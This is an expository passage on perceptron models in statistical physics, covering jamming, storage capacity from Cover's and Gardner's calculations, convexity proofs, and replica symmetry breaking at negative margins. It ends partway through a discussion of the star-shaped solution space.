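# Jamming and Glassy Behaviour in Perceptron Models

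## What is a perceptron, and what do jamming and glassiness mean for it?

A perceptron is the simplest trainable classifier. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the products, and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. Frank Rosenblatt introduced it in 1958 as a model of a single neuron. Training it means adjusting the weights until it gives the right answer on a set of examples, which raises the question of how many examples a given number of weights can handle. Thomas Cover answered one version of that question in 1965 with a geometric counting argument. Elizabeth Gardner began the study of a broader version in 1987 and 1988 using the replica method, which physicists had developed for disordered magnets. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) opens with this history.

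Physicists have since used the perceptron to study jamming, the point at which hard balls are packed so tightly that none of them can move. Franz and Parisi (2015), in *The simplest model of jamming*, showed that the perceptron behaves like such a packing when one parameter is set outside its usual range. Near jamming, the search for good weights becomes glassy, meaning that it can get stuck in very many places and its result depends on where it began.

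### Fitting random examples

The perceptron's weights form a vector w with N components. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any of the perceptron's answers, so we can fix the length of w, by convention to w·w = N. The possible settings of the perceptron are then the points of a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions.

The perceptron is trained on M examples. Each has an input x, whose N components are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a label y, set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The perceptron gets an example right when w·x has the same sign as y, that is, when y(w·x) is positive. Since the input and label appear only as a product, we can merge them into a single vector ξ = yx, called a pattern. Randomly flipping the sign of a Gaussian vector does not change its statistics, so the labels drop out of the problem. The task is then to find a w that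 has a positive product with all M patterns.

One usually asks for a bit more than the right sign. The margin κ (several papers write σ) sets how far on the correct side of the boundary each example must lie, and the slack h is the amount by which an example exceeds that requirement:

h = (ξ·w)/√N − κ

An example is satisfied when its slack is zero or more and violated when its slack is negative. Because of the factor √N, (ξ·w)/√N is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1 when the weight vector is picked without looking at the data. Such a vector satisfies, on average, half the examples at κ = 0 and only about 16% at κ = 1. Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi (2022) explain in *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* that a positive margin keeps the classification correct when a little noise corrupts the inputs.

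The other control parameter is the load, α = M/N, the number of examples per weight. Theorists study the limit in which M and N go to infinity while α stays fixed. In that limit, satisfying weights almost surely exist when the load is below a threshold called the capacity, and almost surely don't when it is above. The problem is in its satisfiable phase below the capacity.

To turn the yes-or-no question into something a computer can work on, one needs a score for how badly a given w fails. Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2017), in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, use the quadratic hinge loss, which is half the sum of the squared slacks of the violated examples:

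L(w) = ½ Σ h², summed over examples with h < 0

A violated example with slack −0.2 adds 0.02 to the loss, while a satisfied example adds nothing, no matter how far it exceeds the margin. The loss is zero exactly when w satisfies every example. Any other penalty that is zero for satisfied examples and positive for violated ones would give the same set of zero-loss weights.

Gradient descent then starts from a random w and moves it in small steps along the sphere, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each violated example pushes w toward its own pattern ξ with a force proportional to the size of the violation, and satisfied examples exert no force. The motion stops when no violated examples remain, or when some remain but their pushes cancel. Nearly all of the model's interesting behaviour occurs in the second case.

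Folena and colleagues acknowledge that there is nothing to learn from random labels. No rule connects inputs to answers, so a perceptron trained on them will do no better than chance on new examples. Random labels make it possible to study fitting in isolation. If N weights can fit M arbitrary answers, then success on M training examples is weak evidence that a machine of that size has found a real pattern. The number of random labels a machine can fit therefore bears on how well trained machines generalise. The random setting also has statistics simple enough for exact calculation, which real data seldom allow.

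### Jamming and glass in ordinary matter

Sand pours like a liquid but holds weight like a solid when it sits in a heap, although its grains are no more orderly than before. *The Jamming Transition and the Marginally Stable Solid* (Arceri, Corwin and O'Hern, 2022) describes foams and emulsions, such as ice cream and mayonnaise, in the same way. It dates the first academic study of jamming to 1727, when the clergyman Stephen Hales squeezed dried peas in an iron pot and examined how they pressed against each other. The particles in all these materials are far too big for heat to move them, and whether they flow depends on how tightly they are confined.

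The standard computer experiment on jamming comes from *Jamming at Zero Temperature and Zero Applied Stress*, by O'Hern, Silbert and colleagues. They placed up to 4,096 soft spheres at random positions in a box and assigned an energy to every overlapping pair. They then moved the spheres to lower the total energy until it was practically zero or stopped falling. At low density the overlaps always disappeared and the energy reached zero, while at high density some overlaps remained and the packing was rigid. The threshold density varied between random starts, but the spread narrowed as the number of spheres grew. For equal spheres in three dimensions, the threshold converged to a density at which the spheres fill a fraction 0.639 of the volume.

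Equal spheres stacked regularly, like a grocer's oranges, fill about 0.74 of the space. Arrangements without overlap therefore exist between 0.639 and 0.74, but a downhill search from a random start does not find them. The perceptron has a closely related gap, but with a different cause, since it has no counterpart to crystals.

A liquid becomes a glass when it cools too fast for its molecules to line up into a crystal. The molecules move more and more sluggishly until they are trapped in a disordered arrangement. Hartarsky and Toninelli (2024), in *Kinetically constrained models*, stress how odd it is that viscosity can rise by more than 14 orders of magnitude over a small drop in temperature, even though you cannot tell the glass from the liquid in a single snapshot of the molecules. In one common class of glass-forming liquids, the time the material needs to rearrange itself grows from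 about a picosecond at the melting point to about 100 seconds at two-thirds of that temperature. Physicists still do not agree on what causes this slowdown.

Particles can form a glass when they are crowded together, as well as when they are cooled. *Glass and Jamming Transitions* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2016) describes hard spheres that move more slowly as their density rises, until they stay close to where they started for as long as any experiment can last. This glass jams when it is compressed as far as possible.

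Physicists' picture of energy as a landscape carries over to computing. Each arrangement of a material's particles is a point in the landscape, and its energy is the height there. Folena and colleagues describe the landscape of a glass as full of disordered valleys of nearly equal depth. The material falls into one of them depending on its history, and slower cooling tends to reach deeper valleys. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, trace how this view spread to hard computational problems from spin glasses, which are magnets whose internal forces conflict so that no arrangement satisfies them all. Treating a problem's cost function as an energy made this possible, and a perceptron's loss is a cost function. A perceptron is glassy when its loss landscape has very many separate low regions, at all scales, so that local search is slow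 and ends in different places.

### One particle among random obstacles

The perceptron is a simplified jamming problem. Franz and Parisi simplified the sphere-packing problem as far as they could, replacing the many spheres that obstruct each other with a single particle among fixed obstacles at random positions. The particle and obstacles all lie on the same N-dimensional sphere of radius √N. Requiring the particle to keep at least a set distance from every obstacle gives the perceptron problem.

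A few lines of algebra show why. Let the particle's position be w. For each pattern ξ, which for simplicity also has length √N, place an obstacle at the opposite point of the sphere, −ξ. The squared distance between particle and obstacle is

|w + ξ|² = N + N + 2 ξ·w = 2N + 2 ξ·w

The perceptron's condition on this example, ξ·w ≥ κ√N, is equivalent to requiring that the particle stay at least R away from the obstacle's centre, with R² = 2N + 2κ√N. Each example is therefore a round obstacle, with its location fixed by the pattern and its size by the margin. Raising the margin enlarges all the obstacles together, much as O'Hern and colleagues compressed their packings by enlarging every sphere.

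| | Sphere packing | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | the centres of all the spheres | one point w, the N weights |
| Constraints | one for each pair of spheres | one for each example |
| Slack | gap between two surfaces | clearance beyond the margin |
| Loss or energy | half the sum of squared overlaps | half the sum of squared violations |
| What makes it harder | more or larger spheres | higher load or larger margin |

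The entries on sphere packing follow Franz and colleagues, who treat it and the perceptron as cases of one task, finding a point that satisfies a long list of inequalities. They prefer the perceptron partly because its random obstacles are fixed, which rules out any crystal, so the calculation can deal with the disordered states directly.

At κ = 0, R = √(2N) and each obstacle covers exactly half the sphere. A positive margin makes the obstacle larger than a hemisphere, and a negative margin makes it smaller. With N = 10,000 and κ = −1, the obstacle reaches 89.4° from its centre, compared with 90° for a hemisphere, but it covers only 16% of the sphere. This is because, in so many dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies within a degree or two of any equator.

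These nearly flat edges are a peculiarity of the model. Kent-Dobias (2025), in *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, points out that the perceptron is a version of the random Lorentz gas, an older model of one particle among spherical obstacles. The ordinary Lorentz gas is set in flat space and has strongly curved obstacles, and it behaves differently from the perceptron despite their shared geometry. The perceptron is therefore exactly equivalent to one particle among obstacles, but any equivalence to a bucket of marbles has to be established by comparing results.

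### Why the sign of the margin matters

When the margin κ is zero or positive, the zero-loss weights form a single connected region. Suppose two weight vectors both satisfy an example ξ, so that each has a product with ξ of at least κ√N. Any point on the line segment between them has a product that is a weighted average of theirs, so it is also at least κ√N. Scaling that point back up to the surface of the sphere multiplies its product by a factor of at least 1, which cannot reduce it because the product is not negative. Every point on the shorter arc between the two solutions therefore satisfies the example. The same argument applies to every example, so the whole arc lies in the solution region, a property called convexity.

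The last step fails when the margin is negative. Suppose the rule allows products down to −0.5 (in units of √N) and the averaged product is −0.4. Stretching by a factor of 1.5 turns it into −0.6, which breaks the rule. The shorter arc between two solutions may therefore pass through an obstacle, and obstacles can close off one part of the solution region from another.

Franz and Parisi find that, even at negative margin, the solutions form one connected region when there are few enough examples, and break up into separate regions only at higher loads. The break-up is also hard to detect. Kent-Dobias notes that the standard calculations show solutions gathering into clusters, but cannot by themselves distinguish separate regions from one connected region of complicated shape.

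The negative margin that allows this richer behaviour also lets the perceptron reach zero loss while mislabelling examples. At κ = −0.5, an example with (ξ·w)/√N = −0.3 has slack +0.2 and counts as satisfied, although the perceptron gives it the wrong label. Franz and colleagues write that with a negative margin the model "cannot be interpreted as a classifier", and Franz and Parisi observe that machine-learning work had mostly kept to positive margins. Researchers use the negative-margin perceptron to study non-convexity because it is about the simplest continuous problem that is non-convex. Real networks are non-convex for other reasons, and how well the perceptron represents them is a separate question.

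### Three patterns on a circle

The smallest case that shows the problem has two weights, so the sphere is a circle and w is an angle from 0° to 360°. We give all vectors length 1 and drop the factor √N. The cosine of the angle between w and each pattern must be at least −0.5, so w must lie within 120° of each pattern. Each pattern therefore creates an obstacle that blocks every direction less than 60° from the point opposite it on the circle.

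Patterns at 0° and 180° leave two separate arcs of solutions. The pattern at 0° blocks the arc from 120° to 240°, and the pattern at 180° blocks the arc from 300° through 0° to 60°, so the solutions lie between 60° and 120° and between 240° and 300°. There can be two arcs because each pattern allows 240° of the circle, and two allowed arcs that long can overlap at both ends. A positive margin would confine w to less than half the circle around each pattern, and two arcs that short can overlap in only one place.

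This pair of patterns also represents the same input with both labels, so no perceptron can classify both examples correctly. With a negative margin, w can still satisfy both constraints. At 250°, for instance, its cosine with the pattern at 0° is −0.34, which is a misclassification but within the allowed margin.

Adding a third pattern at 270° blocks everything from 30° to 150°, which removes the upper arc of solutions. The lower arc, from 240° to 300°, remains, so zero-loss weights still exist and fill a sixth of the circle.

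Gradient descent often misses the solutions. Between 30° and 60° two obstacles overlap, one centred at 0° and one at 90°. The loss there is ½[(cos θ − 0.5)² + (sin θ − 0.5)²], where θ is the angle of w. The first obstacle pushes w to larger angles and the second to smaller ones. These pushes cancel at 45°, where the loss is (0.707 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.043. Moving slightly either way raises the loss, so 45° is a local minimum. By symmetry 135° is another. The loss peaks at 0.125 at the obstacle centres, 0°, 90° and 180°, and where gradient descent ends up depends on which of these peaks its starting angle lies between.

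| Starting angle | Where gradient descent stops | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° | 45° | 0.043 |
| 90° to 180° | 135° | 0.043 |
| 180° to 240° | 240° | 0 |
| 240° to 300° | does not move | 0 |
| 300° to 360° | 300° | 0 |

Half of all starting points end in a local minimum. To get from 45° to the nearest solution, w would have to climb over the peak at 0°, but gradient descent only moves downhill. Successful runs that begin outside the solution arc stop at its edge, because the gradient becomes zero once no constraint is violated. Folena and colleagues compare zero-loss regions to lakes in the landscape, with gradient descent stopping on the shore.

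If we keep the three patterns and vary the required cosine, jamming appears in both senses of the word. Below about −0.71, the obstacles leave gaps around 45° and 135°, and gradient descent reaches zero loss from every starting point. At −0.71 the gaps close and gradient descent jams. Between −0.71 and 0, solutions still exist, but gradient descent finds them from only half of the circle. The arc of solutions at the bottom of the circle keeps shrinking as the required cosine rises, and at 0 it contracts to the single point 270°. This is jamming in the strict sense, the point at which the set of zero-loss weights vanishes.

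## How many random examples can a perceptron fit?

With a margin of zero, a perceptron can fit about twice as many random examples as it has weights. Cover showed this with a counting argument, and Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) also credit a 1962 paper by Wendel in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*. Counting does not work at other margins. For those, Gardner calculated how much of the weight sphere the solutions occupy, which gave the general answer.

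### Counting the labelings

A set of M fixed inputs can be labeled in 2^M ways, and a labeling is separable if some perceptron reproduces it. Each input x splits the space of weights in two with a flat boundary through the origin. Weights on one side give x the label +1, and weights on the other side give it −1. Together the M boundaries cut the space into regions, and two sets of weights produce the same labels exactly when they lie in the same region. The number of separable labelings is therefore the number of regions, R(M, N).

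Now add one more input. Its boundary cuts every region it passes through into two and leaves the others whole. The boundary is itself a flat space of N − 1 dimensions, and the M older boundaries cut it into R(M, N − 1) pieces, one for each region it passes through. Therefore

R(M + 1, N) = R(M, N) + R(M, N − 1)

A single input can take either label, so R(1, N) = 2. A single weight has only its sign to choose, so R(M, 1) = 2. Building up from these two cases gives Cover's formula:

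R(M, N) = 2 Σ (M − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1

The formula holds if any N of the inputs are linearly independent, as random Gaussian inputs are with probability 1. With two weights and four inputs, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labelings out of 16. This matches the geometry, where four lines through the centre of a circle cut it into eight arcs, one for each separable labeling.

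Dividing R(M, N) by 2^M gives the probability that a perceptron can fit random labels. This equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in M − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When M = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than N times. By symmetry, the probability is one half. If M is no larger than N, the probability is 1, and a perceptron can fit any labels.

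The transition from success to failure becomes sharper as the number of weights N grows. With 100 weights, the probability of fitting all the examples falls from about 93% at load 1.8 to about 9% at load 2.2. With 10,000 weights, it falls by a similar amount between loads 1.98 and 2.02. In the limit of infinite N, it drops from 100% to 0% at load 2, the capacity at zero margin.

Cover's count works because the regions fill the weight space without overlapping. A positive margin removes a strip along every boundary, and regions that are too thin disappear. The number that remain depends on the regions' sizes, which the count doesn't take into account. A negative margin widens the regions so that they overlap. Stojnic (2023), in *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity*, describes Cover's result as an isolated success for decades, because even extending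 it to positive margins proved very hard.

### The volume of solutions

Gardner was studying memory in a network of neurons. *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, by Shcherbina and Tirozzi, describes each neuron as taking the value +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of the other neurons' values. The network stores a pattern if it stays in that pattern once it gets there. This requirement splits into a separate condition for each neuron, so each neuron acts as a perceptron whose correct label is its own value in the pattern. A positive margin lets the network return to the pattern from slightly corrupted versions of it. Much of the literature calls the capacity the "storage capacity" because of this connection to memory.

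Gardner asked what fraction V of the weight sphere satisfies every example. V is 1 when there are no examples, shrinks as examples accumulate, and reaches zero when no solutions remain. At zero margin, a fixed weight vector satisfies each random example with probability ½, so the average of V over M random examples is exactly 2^−M.

That average doesn't help find the capacity, because 2^−M is positive at every load. With 100 weights and 300 examples, Cover's formula implies that only about three labelings in a billion are separable. V is zero for all the others, so that small fraction accounts for the entire average of 2^−300.

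The remedy is to average the logarithm of V. Each new example removes some fraction of the remaining volume, so V behaves like a product of many factors and ln V like a sum of many terms. For large N, ln V divided by N is nearly the same for almost every set of examples, a property physicists call self-averaging. The average of ln V therefore describes the typical case.

### The replica calculation

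The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate, while the average of a whole-number power is much easier. The replica method exploits the identity

ln V = limit of (Vⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0

One calculates the average of Vⁿ for positive integers n, finds a formula in n that fits, and then lets n go to zero.

The case n = 2 illustrates the calculation. V² is the probability that two weight vectors, picked independently at random, both satisfy every example. The overlap q = (w₁·w₂)/N measures their similarity and is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. At zero margin, the probability that both vectors satisfy a random example is ¼ if they are perpendicular, ⅓ if they are 60° apart (q = 0.5), and ½ if they are identical. Similar vectors are thus more likely to both satisfy an example, but such pairs are rarer, since the share of pairs with overlap q shrinks like (1 − q²)^(N/2).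 When N is large, the overlap that best balances these two effects dominates the average.

For general n there are n weight vectors, known as replicas, and a table Q that lists the overlap of every pair. Franz and colleagues write the quantity to be balanced as

½ ln det Q + α ln P(Q)

The determinant term measures how common such a set of vectors is, and P(Q) is the probability that all n vectors satisfy one random example.

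Letting n go to zero is the suspect step. A table with 0.3 rows is meaningless, so one has to guess a form for Q that leaves a sensible formula when n is not a whole number. The simplest guess is that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. Physicists call it the replica-symmetric assumption, and it amounts to assuming that the solutions form a single connected region. Under this assumption the typical volume is

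(1/N) ln V = min over q of { α E[ln Φ((√q·u − κ)/√(1−q))] + ½ q/(1−q) + ½ ln(1−q) }

where u is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1, E is the average over u, and Φ(x) is the probability that such a number is below x. The part with u describes a single example. The product of the example with a typical solution has a component √q·u that all solutions share and another, with variance 1 − q, that differs from one solution to the next. Φ gives the probability that the second component carries the total above the margin. The remaining terms measure the room on the sphere for vectors with overlap q.

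At zero margin, the calculation is simple when q = 0.5, because the average of ln Φ(u) is then exactly −1. The minimum falls at this q when the load is about 0.84. Two typical solutions are then 60° apart, and V is roughly e^(−0.686N), while the average volume, 2^−M, is e^(−0.582N). With 100 weights, the typical volume is therefore about 30,000 times smaller than the average.

### The capacity formula

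As examples accumulate, the solution region shrinks and any two solutions in it become more alike. The overlap q rises from 0 towards 1, and the capacity is the load at which it gets there. Franz and Parisi describe this as the region contracting to a point, with ln V heading to minus infinity. In this limit the condition for the minimum simplifies to

α_c(κ) × E[(κ − u)², counted only where u < κ] = 1

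and working out the average gives

α_c(κ) = 1 / [(1 + κ²) Φ(κ) + κ φ(κ)]

where φ(κ) = e^(−κ²/2)/√(2π) is the Gaussian density.

The denominator is the mean squared violation per example of a weight vector picked without looking at the data, for which the slack of an example is u − κ. Satisfied examples count as zero. Under the quadratic hinge loss, such a vector has a loss of ½ α/α_c per weight, so the capacity is the load at which this loss equals ½.

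| Margin κ | Examples a random w satisfies | Its mean squared violation | Capacity from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.925 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.040 | 0.961 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 69% | 0.210 | 4.77 (upper bound only) |
| −1.5 | 93% | 0.023 | 43.77 (upper bound only) |

A perceptron with 1,000 weights can thus fit about 2,000 random examples with no margin, 961 with a margin of 0.5 and 520 with a margin of 1. At zero margin, the formula reproduces Cover's result of 2 examples per weight, although the two calculations use very different methods.

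The capacity can fall below 1 because w has a fixed length. Without that constraint, N weights could give any desired values to the products with fewer than N examples. The shortest weight vector that puts every example exactly on the margin has length √N when the load is 1/(1 + κ²), and exceeds that length at higher loads. This load is 0.5 at margin 1, close to the true capacity of 0.52. It falls further short of the capacity at smaller margins, reaching 0.8 at margin 0.5 and 1 at margin 0. Letting examples exceed the margin therefore doubles the capacity at zero margin but adds only 4% at margin 1.

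These numbers are all for random examples without structure. Gardner also considered patterns whose entries are more often +1 than −1, which makes them resemble one another. The capacity rises as this bias grows, so a load of 2 is not a general limit. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) also treats this case and confirms Gardner's predictions.

### How large the loss is above capacity

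Above the capacity no weight vector reaches zero loss, and the natural question is how low the loss can go. For non-negative margins, Franz and colleagues find a minimum loss per weight of

½ (√(α/α_c) − 1)²

At a margin of 0.5, the capacity is 0.961. At a load of 1.125, about 17% above capacity, the minimum loss is 0.0034 per weight, more than 99% below the 0.585 for a random weight vector. Just above capacity, the minimum loss grows as the square of the excess load, so a perceptron slightly past its capacity can very nearly fit all the examples.

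The best weights are easier to compare with random ones if we list all the violations in one vector, with a zero for each satisfied example. The loss is half the squared length of this vector. The length is √N·√(α/α_c) for a random w and √N·(√(α/α_c) − 1) for the best w, so perfect training shortens the vector by √N at every load above capacity.

### Proofs for non-negative margins

Gardner's calculation gave a formula that mathematicians had reason to trust, but it was not a proof, because nothing justified the replica-symmetric guess or the limit in n. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved the formula for all margins of zero or more, both for the volume at every load below capacity and for the capacity itself. They also showed that ln V is self-averaging. Because V can be zero, for instance when two patterns are opposite, they replaced very small volumes with a tiny positive floor before taking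 the logarithm.

Shcherbina and Tirozzi's proof relies on convexity. A nineteenth-century theorem of Brunn and Minkowski states that the size of a slice cannot shrink and then grow again as a flat plane sweeps through a convex body, which rules out a dumbbell shape. From this they derive that the solutions cluster tightly around a single average in every direction, which is essentially what the replica-symmetric guess assumes. The hardest technical step was going from smoothed constraints, which are easier to handle, to the real ones. Michel Talagrand confirmed the same predictions by a related method.

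Stojnic's 2013 proof of the capacity is much shorter and also yields the minimum loss. It starts from the length of the shortest possible violation vector, which is positive exactly when no solution exists. The difficulty is the M × N table of random numbers that holds the patterns. An inequality due to Yehoram Gordon allows Stojnic to replace the table with just two random vectors, g with M entries and h with N entries. It shows that the shortest violation vector is, up to small corrections, at least as long as

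|(g + κ)₊| − |h|

where (g + κ)₊ means adding κ to every entry of g and setting negative results to zero. For large N the first length is close to √N·√(α/α_c) and the second is close to √N. If the load exceeds α_c, the difference is positive and no solution exists. Squaring it and halving gives exactly the minimum loss that Franz and colleagues obtained with replicas.

The other half of the proof must show that solutions exist below α_c. For a positive margin, Stojnic can let w lie anywhere inside the sphere as well as on it, because any interior solution remains a solution when scaled out to the surface. The enlarged set of weights is convex, so the order of the optimisations over weights and constraints can be reversed. Gordon's inequality then gives a bound in the opposite direction, which meets the first at α_c.

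Convexity also makes the solutions easy to find. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, explain that maximising a positive margin is equivalent to finding the shortest vector in a convex, flat-sided region that does not contain the origin. Any local minimum of this problem is also the global minimum, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. Huang and colleagues conclude that, for non-negative margins, efficient algorithms find solutions whenever they exist.

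### Why the formula is only an upper bound at negative margins

The half of Stojnic's argument that rules out solutions above α_c does not depend on the sign of the margin, so it also holds for negative margins, where Talagrand had conjectured the same bound. At κ = −0.5, for example, no perceptron can fit random examples at a load above 4.77.

The other half fails when the margin is negative, because the zero vector has a product of 0 with every pattern and so satisfies every constraint. Allowing w inside the sphere therefore makes the problem trivial and gives no information about solutions on the surface. Montanari and colleagues describe the same obstacle geometrically. Bringing a negative margin as close to zero as possible is equivalent to finding the longest vector in a region with flat sides. The search can end at any of many corners that are farther from the origin than their surroundings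 but not necessarily the farthest of all.

The replica calculation also runs into trouble at negative margins. Franz and colleagues let the overlaps between replicas differ slightly from one another and found that the equal-overlap solution is stable at positive margins. At negative margins, it becomes unstable before the load reaches the capacity. Once the perceptron's solutions start to split into groups, two from the same group are more alike than two from different groups. In *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013), Stojnic applied Gordon's inequality to an exponential of the original quantity, and the numerical results indicated that the true capacity is below the formula's value. Montanari and colleagues later proved this for sufficiently negative margins.

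## Why does a negative margin make the problem glassy?

At a negative margin, the capacity formula fails because the solutions split into nested groups as the number of examples grows. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking and detect it by comparing pairs of solutions.

### Comparing two random solutions

For a fixed set of examples, two weight vectors can be drawn at random from all those that satisfy it, and their overlap varies from draw to draw. The shape of the overlap distribution reflects how the solutions are arranged.

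With a margin of −0.5 and a load of 1, the replica-symmetric equations give an overlap of 0.26. In this replica-symmetric case, nearly every pair of solutions is about 75° apart when N is large, so the distribution of angles between solutions is a single narrow peak.

Now suppose the solutions fall into three groups, which hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the total volume. Two random solutions land in the same group with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. These pairs have a high overlap, and the other 62% have a lower one, so the overlap distribution has two peaks. Physicists call this one-step replica symmetry breaking.

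If each group of solutions contains smaller groups, which contain still smaller ones, the overlap between two solutions depends on how far down the hierarchy they share a group. With infinitely many levels, the overlaps fill a continuous range. This is called full replica symmetry breaking, and it is characteristic of a glassy landscape with structure at all scales.

In 1979, Giorgio Parisi worked out how to include these hierarchies in the replica calculation for spin glasses. The table of overlaps between replicas, which previously had the same number everywhere, now has blocks of high overlap along its diagonal, with smaller blocks of even higher overlap inside them. Each level of blocks is one step of symmetry breaking.

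A group in this sense need not be an isolated region, since narrow passages may join it to others.

### Why the sign of the margin decides

The equal-overlap assumption has a built-in test of consistency, which Franz and colleagues apply across the whole range of margins and loads. It has a simple meaning for a single example. The example's product with the weights varies from one solution to the next. If we left that example out of the training set, its product would have a Gaussian spread. Putting it back cuts off everything below the margin, which narrows the spread. Let W be the fraction by which the variance shrinks. W is close to 0 for an example that the other constraints already keep well above the margin, and close to 1 for one that they push hard against it. Equal overlaps are consistent as long as

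α × E[W²] < 1

where E is the average over examples. Once this quantity reaches 1, a slight tendency of the solutions to form groups no longer dies out.

Near the replica-symmetric capacity all solutions are almost identical, so W is 1 for the examples that press against the margin and 0 for the rest. The pressing examples make up a fraction Φ(κ) of the total. Inserting the capacity formula gives

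α_c Φ(κ) = 1 / [1 + κ (κ + φ(κ)/Φ(κ))]

The inner bracket is positive for every κ, so the result is below 1 for a positive margin (0.66 at 0.5), exactly 1 at zero, and above 1 for a negative margin (1.47 at −0.5). With a negative margin, the assumption of a single group therefore always fails before the load reaches the formula's capacity. Franz and colleagues find the same dividing line in the unsatisfiable phase, where replica symmetry breaks at any load above 2 as soon as the margin drops below zero.

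### The phases as the load rises

At a margin of −0.5, α × E[W²] reaches 1 at a load of about 3.95, where typical solutions have an overlap of about 0.90. At a margin of −1.5, it reaches 1 at a load of about 19, where the overlap is about 0.50. What happens beyond this point depends on the margin, and the boundaries between the different cases are near −1.5 and −2.05 according to Franz and colleagues' criteria.

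For margins between 0 and about −1.5, the single peak spreads continuously into a range of overlaps, and the solutions pass directly from one group to full symmetry breaking. The groups are hard to tell apart at first and become more distinct as the number of examples grows.

For margins between about −1.5 and −2.05, the peak splits into two peaks that start at the same place and move apart as the load rises. The solutions therefore first form groups with no further structure inside them, and full symmetry breaking occurs only at a higher load.

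For margins below about −2.05, the groups of solutions are already well separated when they first appear. Three transitions occur, in the same sequence that theorists find in hard spheres in very high dimensions.

| Load | Overlaps of random pairs | Arrangement of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Below the dynamical transition | one peak | one group |
| Dynamical to Kauzmann | one peak | exponentially many groups |
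| Kauzmann to Gardner | two peaks | a few groups hold most of the volume |
| Above Gardner | one peak and a separate continuous range | each group contains a hierarchy of smaller ones |

Past the dynamical transition, a process that moves through the solutions in small steps has trouble leaving the group in which it starts. It is still true that two random solutions almost never share a group, because there are exponentially many groups, so the distribution of overlaps does not change. The total volume of solutions changes smoothly at the transition.

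As the load rises further, the number of groups that matter falls. At the Kauzmann transition, this number stops being exponential in N, pairs from the same group become common, and the second peak appears. At the Gardner transition, the groups break up. Elizabeth Gardner found this transition in a spin glass in 1985, shortly before her work on the perceptron.

Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, added another boundary to this diagram. Within the region of full symmetry breaking, the range of overlaps can develop a gap, which matters for a class of message-passing algorithms. There is no gap at a margin of −1.27 and a load of 18, but there is one at a margin of −1.4 and a load of 26.7.

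These boundaries are all replica predictions about solutions picked uniformly at random. An algorithm may well find solutions of a much rarer kind.

### The true capacity

Full replica symmetry breaking occurs along the whole capacity line at negative margins. As the load approaches capacity, many small groups of solutions shrink to points at the same time. The overlap within the smallest groups goes to 1, but overlaps between groups stay below 1. In the replica-symmetric formula, all overlaps go to 1 together, so it overestimates the capacity.

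Allowing a single step of symmetry breaking already corrects most of the error. The appendix to Annesi and colleagues' paper contains the one-step formula, which for the perceptron takes the form

α = [ln(1 + t(1−q)) + tq/(1 + t(1−q))] / (−2 E_u ln E_v e^(−tV²/2))

The violation of an example is V = max(0, κ + √q·u + √(1−q)·v), where u and v are independent standard Gaussian variables and q is the overlap between groups. The parameter t controls how strongly the solutions are grouped. The one-step capacity is the minimum of the expression over q and t. As t goes to zero, the expression becomes 1/E[V²], the replica-symmetric formula.

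| Margin | Symmetry breaks at load | Replica-symmetric capacity | One-step capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.95 | 4.77 | 4.70 |
| −1.5 | 19 | 43.77 | 36.6 |

The correction lowers the estimated capacity by 1.5% at a margin of −0.5 and by 16% at −1.5. At −1.5, a perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit about 36,600 random examples, about 7,000 fewer than the simpler formula predicts.

Further steps change the result much less. To get the exact value, Annesi and colleagues solved the equations with many steps, 100 in the calculations they report in most detail. They started with a guess for the overlaps, calculated the distribution of slacks that guess implied, used that distribution to improve the overlaps, and repeated until nothing changed.

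The equations are awkward to solve at the capacity, so Annesi and colleagues solved them at lower loads and extrapolated. At each load they computed how fast ln V falls as the margin rises, divided by the number of examples. Physicists call this rate the reduced pressure, because raising the margin enlarges the obstacles around the particle. If the space left to the particle has a small width ε in each of N directions, V is roughly ε^N, and moving every wall inward by a small fixed distance lowers ln V by an amount proportional to 1/ε. The pressure therefore grows without limit as the space closes up. Near the capacity it grows as 1/(α_c − α), so its inverse falls linearly to zero. Annesi and colleagues fitted a line to the inverse and took the load where it reaches zero as the capacity.

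The capacity curve that Annesi and colleagues computed for the perceptron lies just below the one-step curve. Kent-Dobias uses the one-step curve in his own phase diagram because the difference would be too small to see. In the two-layer networks that Annesi and colleagues also treat, the last correction is half a percent or less. At both margins they tried, −0.5 and −1.5, gradient descent stopped finding solutions at a load clearly below the exact capacity.

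Mathematicians have proved the replica-symmetric upper bound but not the exact value. The derivation of the exact value relies on the replica method and the 1/(α_c − α) law, and Annesi and colleagues point out that this law is unproved.

### A star-shaped set of solutions

At low loads, where all random pairs of solutions have the same overlap, the solutions form a region that is simple in a sense, but the shortest path between two solutions usually leaves the region.

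At a margin of −0.5 and a load of 1, two typical solutions have an overlap of 0.26. Halfway along the straight line between them, the vector has only 0.79 of the required length, and scaling it back up to the sphere can push negative products below the margin. *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) uses a replica calculation to show that a positive fraction of the examples fall below the margin at every point between two typical solutions.

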